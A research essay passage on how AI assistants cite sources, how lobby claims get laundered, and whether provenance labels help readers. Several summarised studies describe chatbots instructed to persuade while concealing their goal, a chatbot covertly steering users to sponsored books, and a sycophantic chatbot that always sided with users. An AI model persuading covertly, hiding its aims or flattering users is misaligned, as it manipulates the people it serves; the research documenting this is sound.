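| Google | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

Under the scoring formula, a single reference in the answer gives a page 0.20 × 1/3, or about 0.07. The averages for Google and Perplexity are lower than that, so they must have listed some pages that their answers never referred to. A reader who opens one link from a long list may easily pick a page that contributed little to the answer.

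The score is a poor measure of laundering, though, because a page that supplied one sentence in a long answer would share little wording with the rest of it. That sentence could contain the claim about 4,000 jobs, which is all Ruth remembers. Asking again may not help her find the source either. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated questions about consumer products and found that the same question could bring up different sources.

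A working link can also lead to a page that an AI wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos found 26,266 different cited pages and could read the text of 73% of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of those readable pages. The share was 7% for ChatGPT, 9% for Perplexity, 15% for Gemini and 28% for Copilot.

The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among the citations, the real figure would be about 23%. An AI-written page may be accurate and may name its sources. But if it doesn't name them, Ruth has followed a link from one summary to another, and any mention of the restaurant owners may have been lost before the assistant searched.

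### How often people open the links

The best evidence on clicking comes from browsing records. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

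The 1% is approximate. Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary, which would make the figure too low, but it also counted any click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the search results as a click on the summary, which would make it too high. To see what each page had contained, Pew ran the searches again in April, when some summaries may have changed. The summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people may click less after a question anyway. These details hardly affect the main result that almost nobody followed the summary's links.

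Surveys give a very different impression. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of people in 27 countries said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source. That is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots. Only 9% did, so the share among users is:

4% ÷ 9% = 44%

Both figures are rounded, so the true share could be between about 37% and 53%. The survey's figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) are much higher than 4%, but far more people use those for news, so comparing the three is of little use for understanding how chatbot users behave.

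*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. People may also overstate how often they check, since checking sounds responsible.

Part of the gap between 44% and 1% comes from counting people in one case and visits in the other. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over it. Of the participants who had citations, 42% looked at one at least once, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say that she checks sources, yet Pew would record no click for the other nine.

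Pew recorded Google searches on every subject, while the Reuters Institute asked people about news, and those who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in it. For a chatbot user asking about a wage law, the real rate is probably between the two studies' figures, but nearer to Pew's because Pew recorded what people did instead of asking them.

A reader who already trusts the summary has little reason to check its sources. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

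### What people look for when they check

In the Reuters Institute's survey, chatbot users who do click through were more likely than people who click through from search engines or social media to say that they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. They were less likely to say that they wanted more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media).

People's behaviour after they click is less encouraging. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults research everyday scientific questions with Google and with Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot. One task was to advise a friend considering buying an expensive juice detox.

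With Google, 23 of the 30 participants went to official sources, such as a health ministry, even when these weren't the first results. In interviews, 26 said they were wary of commercial interests. With Bing Chat, half opened the links, but they did so to check whether the chatbot had summarised the pages correctly, not to judge who had written them. Twelve said they judged the chatbot by the kinds of sources it listed, and one student complained of getting news sites instead of scientific ones. Nobody asked the chatbot how expert its sources were or why it had chosen them.

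This was a small study from 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, so they may have checked more than usual. But if Ruth had the habit it describes, a citation to the *Shift Ledger* would not help her judge the source. She would open the link, find the figure of 4,000 jobs and correctly conclude that the assistant had reported the article accurately. She would not learn about the restaurant owners unless she also looked for the page about the site's funding.

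### Links make answers more trusted

Most readers see the links without opening them, so the appearance of a link matters as well as what it leads to. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got citations picked at random from other people's questions.

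Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none.

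The paper reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but it doesn't test whether that last 0.13 differs from zero. It also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten, so the results are less certain than they look. The experiment does suggest that people can sometimes tell a relevant citation from an irrelevant one.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have made them doubtful, or doubtful people may have been more likely to check, and the experiment can't separate the two. Among answers with random citations that somebody had checked, average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations. Checking a random citation may therefore cancel the trust gained by including it. But people who had checked one didn't clearly trust the chatbot's later answers less.

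Li and Aral ran a larger and better controlled experiment in the spring of 2024. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and inflation. The text was the same for everyone, but one group also saw clickable references. These raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. As a share of the scale, the effect on trust was about a third as large as the one Ding and colleagues found.

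For some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each question, but there was no sign that the extra time helped them spot the bad links. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. Their conclusion is fair for a single bad link, but the experiment doesn't show that a completely invented list would create as much trust.

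References clearly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration or taxes. People may have firmer opinions about the last three subjects, so Ruth's wage law seems closer to the first three.

*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) also reports a survey finding that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands the answers cite. News publishers have an interest in that finding, but it is plausible. If it holds, the restaurant owners gain more when a well-known newspaper repeats their number than when an assistant links to their own site.

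A good source is a reason to believe an answer, so higher trust isn't a problem in itself. Citations would be useful if they made people rely less on wrong answers without making them rely less on right ones, but trust ratings don't measure this. A suitable experiment would give people correct and incorrect answers, each with and without sources, and count how often they used the incorrect ones. It would still miss Ruth's problem, because the figure of 4,000 is correct.

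Li and Aral also showed another group coloured highlighting, which readers could see without clicking. Orange marked statements for which a search had found conflicting evidence or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than references raised it. Trust was 0.34 points lower when only orange appeared than when green also marked the supported statements. Readers responded to warnings in the text, although they mostly missed faulty links beside it.

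### A thousand readers

Small losses add up quickly when a citation has to pass five steps. If each step worked for 80% of the readers who reached it, the share who got through them all would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

Opening a link is much rarer than that. The next example follows 1,000 people who ask about the wage law and get an answer with a citation for the 4,000 jobs figure. The percentages are invented, though the evidence above makes them reasonable guesses. Each one applies only to the people left after the previous step.

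| Step | Succeeds for | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The link leads to the *Shift Ledger* | 80% | 800 |
| The page supports the sentence | 90% | 720 |
| The reader notices the link | 50% | 360 |
| The reader opens it or recognises the name | 20% | 72 |
| The reader learns who is behind the site and discounts the claim | 50% | 36 |

Only 36 of the 1,000 discount the number because of who chose it. Perfect citations, with the first two steps at 100%, would raise this to 50. A famous source would raise it more. If the link were to RT and 70% of those who noticed it recognised the outlet, 126 would discount the number, even with the other steps unchanged. The figure is much lower using Pew's click rate. If 1% of the 720 opened the link and nobody recognised the name, about four people would discount the number.

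Some of the 36 would have doubted the number anyway. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked the citations trusted the answer less, so sceptical readers probably check citations more often than trusting ones do.

Meanwhile, the link makes the answer slightly more convincing to everyone else. If it raises trust by 0.09 points on average, as in Li and Aral's experiment, the total gain across 1,000 readers is 90 points. To cancel that, each of the 36 would have to lower their trust by 2.5 points on a seven-point scale, which would be a very large drop for an accurate figure from a source with a stake in the claim. On these assumptions, citing the *Shift Ledger* would leave readers, on average, trusting the claim a little more than if the assistant had cited nothing.

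The weakest steps are those where the reader must notice a link and follow it. An assistant could avoid them by attributing the figure to a restaurant owners' association in the sentence itself. If it did this in the same 720 answers, and 90% of readers took in the name and half of those discounted the claim, the total would be 324 instead of 36. But the assistant would first have to find out who funds the *Shift Ledger*, which isn't stated in the article it cites.

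## Labels that show where a claim comes from

A provenance label is a visible statement of who stands behind a claim and what interest or leaning they have. An assistant labels the 4,000 jobs figure, for example, by attributing it to a restaurant owners' association. Most of the labels that lawmakers and researchers discuss convey something else, often that a machine wrote the text.

| What the label covers | What Ruth might read | Does it reveal the restaurant owners? |
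|---|---|---|
| Machine authorship | "AI-generated content" | No |
| Intent to persuade | "This chatbot's instructions are to argue against the wage law" | Only if they run the chatbot |
| Outlet | "According to the *Shift Ledger*" | Only if she knows the site |
| Leaning or ownership | "According to the *Shift Ledger*, which a restaurant owners' association funds" | Yes |

### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

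In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no clear difference to the size of the increase.

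The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its margin of error includes a 1.7-point drop in persuasion from the AI label compared with no label, a little under a fifth of the total. The word "expert" may also have added some authority that an ordinary notice wouldn't have.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the plainer version in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their study, 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. Support rose by 13.1 points in that group and by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. Ruth wouldn't either, since she chose to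 ask an assistant.

Labels of this kind might do harm. In an experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short science posts written by GPT-4, four accurate and four based on debunked rumours. A red notice that the text was AI-generated made the accurate posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as poor at explaining things, which makes true claims less believable. The experiment used only four false posts, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

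*Label Over Logic?* (2026) raises the possibility that labels distract readers from the argument. Participants judged comments that were either sound or fallacious. Some comments had a label naming the author as a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. People were slightly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones when there was no label (3.79 against 3.90), but this difference was no longer clear when there was one. The experiment didn't establish that the labels caused the change, so it is only weak evidence that they distract readers.

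### Telling readers that someone wants to persuade them

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. Persuasion in this group was 6.3 points, about half that in the other groups. Participants who had read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

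All three groups had already read that the chat was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The experiment had no group without that statement, so the statement's effect is unknown, but people who had read it still moved by 12 or 13 points. If a general mention of an interested party offers so little protection, the word "critics" in Ruth's answer probably offers even less.

The size of the drop may depend on the instruction to conceal the goal. Most people would resent discovering such an instruction, whatever they thought of the policy, and an honest campaign would have none to disclose. The experiment tested all the instructions together, so it doesn't show what effect a plain statement of purpose would have.

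People rarely recognise this kind of persuasion on their own. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book, some with help from a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles. Only 17.9% of the people it tried to persuade noticed anything wrong, and only 9.5% did when the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

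A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning plus a sentence about the harm this can do. Both groups trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner did, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right and about as willing to make amends.

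The title is a little too definite. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat a benefit as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more, and only one of the four comparisons that tested the explicit warnings against influence met that standard. Even so, any benefit was small, and much smaller than the effect of showing people a chatbot's instructions. One reason for the difference may be that the banner described something the chatbot "may" do, while the instructions described what it was about to do. Flattery may also be harder to resist than an argument about policy, because people want it to be true.

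An intent notice on the assistant would not help Ruth. Her assistant has no instructions to argue against the wage law, so an accurate notice would have nothing to disclose. The restaurant owners are the ones who want to persuade her, so a label on the claim itself would have to disclose their motive.

### Naming or rating the outlet

An outlet's name is the simplest label to add, but there is little sign that it changes what people believe. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made publishers' names more or less visible beside news headlines. This had no significant effect on how true the headlines seemed, apparently because readers relied more on whether a headline was plausible. The claim about 4,000 restaurant jobs is very plausible, so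 naming its outlet may not make readers doubt it.

A rating could help readers who don't know the outlet. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) paid some participants to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a green shield beside reliable sites and a red one beside unreliable ones in search results and social feeds. Over about three weeks in 2020, the shields produced no measurable change in which sites people visited or in their belief in popular false stories. The survey covered 3,337 people and could have detected quite small effects on belief.

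The browsing results are less conclusive, because more than 65% of the 968 people whose browsing Aslett and colleagues tracked hadn't visited an unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment. In the tenth of people with the worst news diets, average quality rose by 5.4% while the shields were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after they stopped working. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis and call the result suggestive.

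These ratings measure whether a source is reliable, not whether it has a stake in a claim. CNN and Fox News both had green shields. The *Shift Ledger* might get one too, since its figure is correct, and the shield would then make Ruth less likely to wonder who chose the figure.

State-media labels come closer to showing a source's interest, because they identify the government behind an outlet. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* tested the small grey tags that Twitter used in 2022. The researchers showed 2,555 Americans true and false tweets from state outlets, with tags naming China, Serbia or no country. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the accuracy of the false tweets 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one. A fact-check label, which was larger, blue and directly below the tweet, lowered the rating to 1.73.

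Most people hadn't noticed the tags. Between 15% and 31% correctly remembered seeing one, depending on the version, compared with 52% for the fact-check label. An earlier experiment by Arnold and colleagues, which the paper discusses, used a red warning symbol and did reduce belief. Some readers may also have misunderstood the term, since a third of participants said they trusted "state-affiliated media" at least moderately. The tags seemed to make false tweets more believable to the people with the most trust in such media.

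Research on Facebook's labels found a similar problem with visibility. Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement* reports that the labels made people less likely to engage with Russian and Chinese posts only if those people noticed the labels. Responses also depended on the country, and people reacted favourably to a label identifying an outlet as controlled by the Canadian state.

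The labels seem to have affected sharing more than belief. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts and found that people shared the accounts' tweets less after Twitter introduced its labels. This is consistent with the finding on belief, because someone who believes a story may still not want friends to see that it came from a Chinese state outlet. Sharing also takes a moment's thought, which gives a person another chance to notice the label.

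Labels for domestic politics have a further difficulty, because readers' own politics affect how much bias they see. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, people saw less bias in articles that agreed with their politics. A warning beforehand and notes marking biased passages in the text made readers more aware of biased reporting. Political labels didn't, though they changed where readers placed an article on the political spectrum. None of these had any general effect on readers' attitudes to the topics.

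Someone also has to decide which sources get a label. In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American broadcaster National Public Radio "state-affiliated media", then dropped all its state-media labels the same month. An assistant that labelled thousands of outlets would face many such disputes, and most interest groups are less well known than a national broadcaster.

### Putting the interest in the sentence

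The closest evidence on a label such as "which a restaurant owners' association funds" comes from two experiments by Ecker and colleagues. In the second, 564 people read short invented news articles. One article reported a false claim about a menopause drug, attributing it to a researcher for some readers and to *Frontier Magazine* for others. One version of the article then disclosed that the source received money from a pharmaceutical trade group involved in lobbying, and another described the source's history of false and misleading claims. Participants then answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

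| What the article contained | Claim from a person | Claim from an outlet |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| False claim and a conflict of interest | 5.09 | 5.18 |
| False claim and a poor record | 4.71 | 5.30 |

For an outlet, the unchallenged claim raised reliance by 2.43 points, and disclosing the conflict of interest removed 1.53 of them:

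1.53 ÷ 2.43 = 63%

That is a large effect for a sentence about money, and much larger than any effect of the grey tags. *Frontier Magazine* is also very similar to the *Shift Ledger*. Readers could hardly miss the sentence, because it was part of the article, and it gave them a specific reason to doubt this source on this subject.

An assistant's label would probably do less. In the first experiment, the passages that challenged a claim also told readers to disregard it, which an assistant wouldn't do just because a lobby had paid for an article. The topics were deliberately unpolitical, so readers had no side to defend. They also answered the questions roughly a minute after reading, so they had little time to forget the conflict of interest.

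All the claims were also false, so people were right to doubt them. Ruth has no reason to doubt that restaurant employment fell by 4,000, but she should ask what usually happens in winter. None of the questions in these experiments would have measured that kind of doubt. The damage to a source's reputation also spread to its other claims. After people learned about the outlet's funding, their average belief in its new statements fell from 5.89 to 4.70, although nobody had shown that those statements were wrong.

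A direct correction worked better than attacking the source. In the first experiment, with 292 people, disclosing a conflict of interest removed about 62% of the false claim's influence, a correction removed about 82%, and the two together removed nearly all of it. For Ruth, combining them would mean a sentence that names the restaurant owners and adds that restaurants in the state lose several thousand jobs every winter.

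An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that AI assistants link to Canadian news sites but rarely name the newsroom in the text that people read. When researchers asked for sources, though, AI Productivity reports that Claude named the outlet in 97% of answers, Gemini in 95%, ChatGPT in 86% and Grok in 74%. Companies could therefore fairly easily make assistants name the outlet by default. Naming the funder is harder, and an assistant that gets it wrong could falsely accuse an outlet of taking a lobby's money.

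Making sources more visible may make a biased claim more convincing. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared several ways of showing sources in conversational search. When the sources appeared in a sidebar, people came to agree more with the claims than when no sources were shown, even when there were few sources. Columbia Journalism Review describes one likely reason. People in a study of AI and news scanned the citations for names such as *The New York Times* or CNN and took them as a sign of credibility.

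A name can therefore make readers more careful or less careful, depending on what they associate with it. "According to the *Shift Ledger*" sounds like ordinary reporting, and might help the restaurant owners more than it hurts them. But the clause about who funds the site should make Ruth think again. No published experiment appears to have put such a clause into an assistant's answer and measured whether it changed people's belief in a partisan claim.

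### Before the claim, after it, and two weeks later

Research on the sleeper effect suggests that people stay doubtful longer when they get a reason for doubt before the message. Grady, Ditto and Loftus tested this with news headlines in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*. Participants read 15 headlines, including three the researchers had made up. Some had to click through a warning before seeing each false headline, some saw the warning directly below it, and others learned that it was false only after they had rated it.

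At first, the early warning lowered belief in false headlines that suited the reader's party by 1.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and in those that didn't by 0.73, compared with the ratings people gave before they had any warning. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the headlines again, this time without warnings. Belief was now similar and moderate in all three groups, and people again rated headlines that suited their side half a point higher. On average, they judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true.

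The early warning still worked slightly better than the one below the headline (by 0.29 points), but not clearly better than the correction afterwards. Every group had received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show how much higher belief would have been without one. But people who have read "entirely made up and false", a much stronger warning than a clause about who funds a website, can still find the same story fairly believable two weeks later.

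Only 40% of participants were sure that they had seen the false headlines before. Among participants who had received the early warning, those who remembered a headline better believed it more. The headlines seem to have stayed familiar after the reason to doubt them faded, as Begg's model of truth judgements would predict.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compares a warning about the source with a correction of the content. Spearing and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and tested it on 1,223 people in two experiments. Before the article, some participants read a passage on why AI text can be biased or invented. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced their views about as much as it influenced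 other participants' views. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no detectable effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence.

In the second experiment, some people finished the article and then read that fact-checkers had found parts of it misleading, along with the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The advance warning alone reduced it by 0.25, which wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two reductions. Only people who got both the warning and the fact-check ended up with views that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of people who hadn't read the misleading arguments.

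Spearing and colleagues think the warned readers had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong. Ruth would be in the same position if she learned from a label about the restaurant owners but not about the winter. She would have a reason to look for a flaw in the argument but wouldn't know where to look.

Word order in an assistant's sentence probably matters less than whether the label is there the next time Ruth comes across the claim. A company can repeat a label every time its own assistant gives the figure, but it can't attach one to a friend's post or to what Ruth tells her colleague at lunch.

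### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, though the Act doesn't prescribe how the notice should look. The label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found ineffective was a prominent version of this notice. They tested it in Britain on a chatbot built to persuade, so their result doesn't show that such notices are useless for other purposes, such as telling people which posts in a social media feed came from a machine.

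The duty concerns the machine the user is talking to, not the sources behind its answer. An assistant can comply fully and still give Ruth the 4,000 jobs figure without mentioning the *Shift Ledger*. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material, but that summary describes the model as a whole and wouldn't show which source was behind a particular sentence.

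Another EU law comes closer to what she needs. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisements targeted using personal data must also include an explanation of how the data was used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the law as a model for rules on persuasive chatbots, whose operators would have to disclose what they want the chatbot to achieve. They add that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because an operator could lie.

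Even that rule wouldn't cover an assistant that merely repeats a lobby's claim, because its operator would have no persuasive purpose to declare. The advertising regulation doesn't cover chatbots. If the restaurant owners bought a political advertisement in the EU, it would have to carry their name, but the regulation wouldn't require an assistant summarising the advertisement to include the name.

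## Retrieval grounding and how models weigh sources

An assistant can name the restaurant owners only if information about them reaches the model before it writes its answer. Retrieval grounding, in which the assistant bases its answer on pages it fetches, can supply that information. Zhang and colleagues put about 600 prompts to three AI search products, ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, and each ran a search for more than 98% of them.

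### From Ruth's question to the answer

Between Ruth's question and the finished answer there are seven steps.

1. Query. The model turns her question into search terms, such as "minimum wage law restaurant jobs". These may match the *Shift Ledger*'s headline closely, but they don't ask who is making the claim.
2. Search. A search engine returns a list of results. The agents that Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested received up to ten, each with a title, some text and a web address. The address preserves the outlet's name. The page about the site's funding doesn't come up, because it has nothing to do with wages.
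3. Ranking. Some search engines move publishers they consider authoritative up the list. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) points out that this works for people, who can look at the publisher before relying on a page. A model may get the order without the reasons for it.
4. Selection. The model uses some results and ignores others. If it picks a local newspaper's copy of the story, the *Shift Ledger*'s name is gone.
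5. Reading. Many systems give the model only the passage that best matches the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, imitated such a system, with passages that averaged 365 words and carried no web address, date or page heading. Even if the *Shift Ledger* printed a notice about its owners at the foot of every page, the passage about the 4,000 jobs would probably leave it out.
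6. Writing. The model condenses several passages into a few sentences, and a named group becomes "critics".
7. Citation. The system attaches links, which lead to pages and not to the interests behind them.

An assistant can search more than once, so it could look up the *Shift Ledger* before using its number, but the usual sequence doesn't require it to.

The pages that most influence an answer may also repeat claims that originated elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the products often selected news pages, but encyclopedia pages, which take their facts from other sources, appeared to influence the answers about three times as much.

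### A faithful summary without the name

Suppose a business daily reports the claim carefully: "The restaurant owners' association blames the new law for 4,000 lost jobs. State figures show that restaurant employment fell by that number between September and March." The assistant condenses this to "Restaurant employment fell by 4,000 in the six months after the law took effect."

The summary is accurate, and a program that compared it with the article would find support for every word. But the summary omits the association and the hint that somebody chose those six months for a reason. Checking for support only detects unsupported additions, so it misses omissions like these.

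Grounding therefore helps with the question "Is this in a document?", and products handle that fairly well. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which the cited pages failed to support about 11% of factual claims. Whether Ruth should believe the document is a separate question. The answer depends on how likely its publisher would have been to make the claim if it were false:

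odds after reading = odds before × P(publishes the claim if true) ÷ P(publishes the claim if false)

As an invented example, suppose Ruth starts out thinking it equally likely that the law did or didn't eliminate 4,000 jobs. The restaurant owners would blame the law 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. An independent economist would blame it 80% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it hadn't.

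Restaurant owners: 1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, or a probability of 51%

Economist: 1 × 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, or a probability of 89%

The owners' claim should hardly change her mind, while the economist's should change it a great deal. If both published the same sentence, a grounding check would pass an answer based on either.

### Relevance before reputation

Wan and colleagues tested which web pages influence a model's answer when they conflict. They took questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, found real web passages on each side, and gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no". They counted a passage as winning when the model's answer matched it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

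Relevance to the question mattered most. Opening a passage with a line saying it was about the question made the model's answer substantially more likely to agree with that passage. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective didn't help, and some style changes made agreement less likely. This would favor lobby groups, which can easily write a page around the exact question people ask.

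The experiment didn't show the models where the passages came from, so it tested the effect of style and relevance, not reputation. One passage on the "no" side came from a Reuters article that quoted the International Sweeteners Association and a beverage industry council at length. The models could answer only yes or no, so their answers couldn't mention either group.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) did show models the sources. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites, and labelled each document with a web address. The documents ranged from imitations of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the most reliable, to fan fiction and anonymous rants, which were among the least reliable. Ahdritz and Kleiman told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

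The models did three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to give it. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different numbers. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the unreliable document. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if there was one, was in the style of *Britannica*.

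| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give the encyclopedia's number | Used fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Every model included some unreliable material in its summaries. The models could identify the better sources when asked, but they didn't consistently apply that judgement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing that needs caution, but its summary included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction.

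The results for o3 are the most relevant to Ruth. When two numbers conflicted, o3 almost always chose the better source, but it used the worse source in nearly half of its summaries when nothing contradicted it. The *Shift Ledger*'s figure is correct, so no reliable page will contradict it.

Fan fiction is also easier to recognize as unreliable than a lobby's news site. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the test of conflicting facts with real news articles, pairing Reuters articles with similarly written ones from unreliable sites. GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% for the invented documents.

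The summary task counts any use of the unreliable document's fact as a failure, which is a limitation for studying laundering. Leaving out a political claim isn't always best. Ruth may want to know what the restaurant owners are saying, as long as the answer attributes it to them.

### How much a name counts

Research suggests that models respond to a source's name, sometimes too strongly. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and the larger models had stronger preferences. Telling the models to ignore the source made little difference.

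Whether a model recognises an outlet can depend on how the outlet's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this by imitating names that models favour. Impostors already copy trusted outlets, as in the video that imitated *Le Point* and misled Meta AI.

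In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. The sources were invented, so the models couldn't know their track records. The models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured a fact with any named source over one without. A source that sounds like a newspaper, such as the *Shift Ledger*, may therefore gain some weight from its title alone.

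Repetition could reverse these preferences. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the probability of a model choosing that user's answer over the government's rose by 30 percentage points on average. Identical tables from two different users had a similar effect (34 points), but when both names appeared above a single table, the effect was only 6 points. The models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. If ten sites have copied the 4,000 jobs figure from the *Shift Ledger*, a search that returns several of them could have the same effect.

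These models are fairly old, but Song and colleagues' experiment in October 2026 included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and compared results that met the user's requirements equally well. Every model favoured some sites over others. When a favoured site's result met one requirement fewer than a disfavoured site's, and the model chose only one of them, it picked the worse result 68% of the time. When the disfavoured site had the worse result, the model picked it 2% of the time. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones.

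The experiment shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily judge a page more by its content and less by its name. But choosing a hotel differs from weighing a political claim, and a site's reputation can be useful evidence.

Progress is clearer on known falsehoods. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, assistants left a false claim unchallenged in only 12 of 180 answers, according to Abu-Fadel. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled, Gemini identified the claim as part of a Russian disinformation campaign, which is the kind of attribution Ruth needs.

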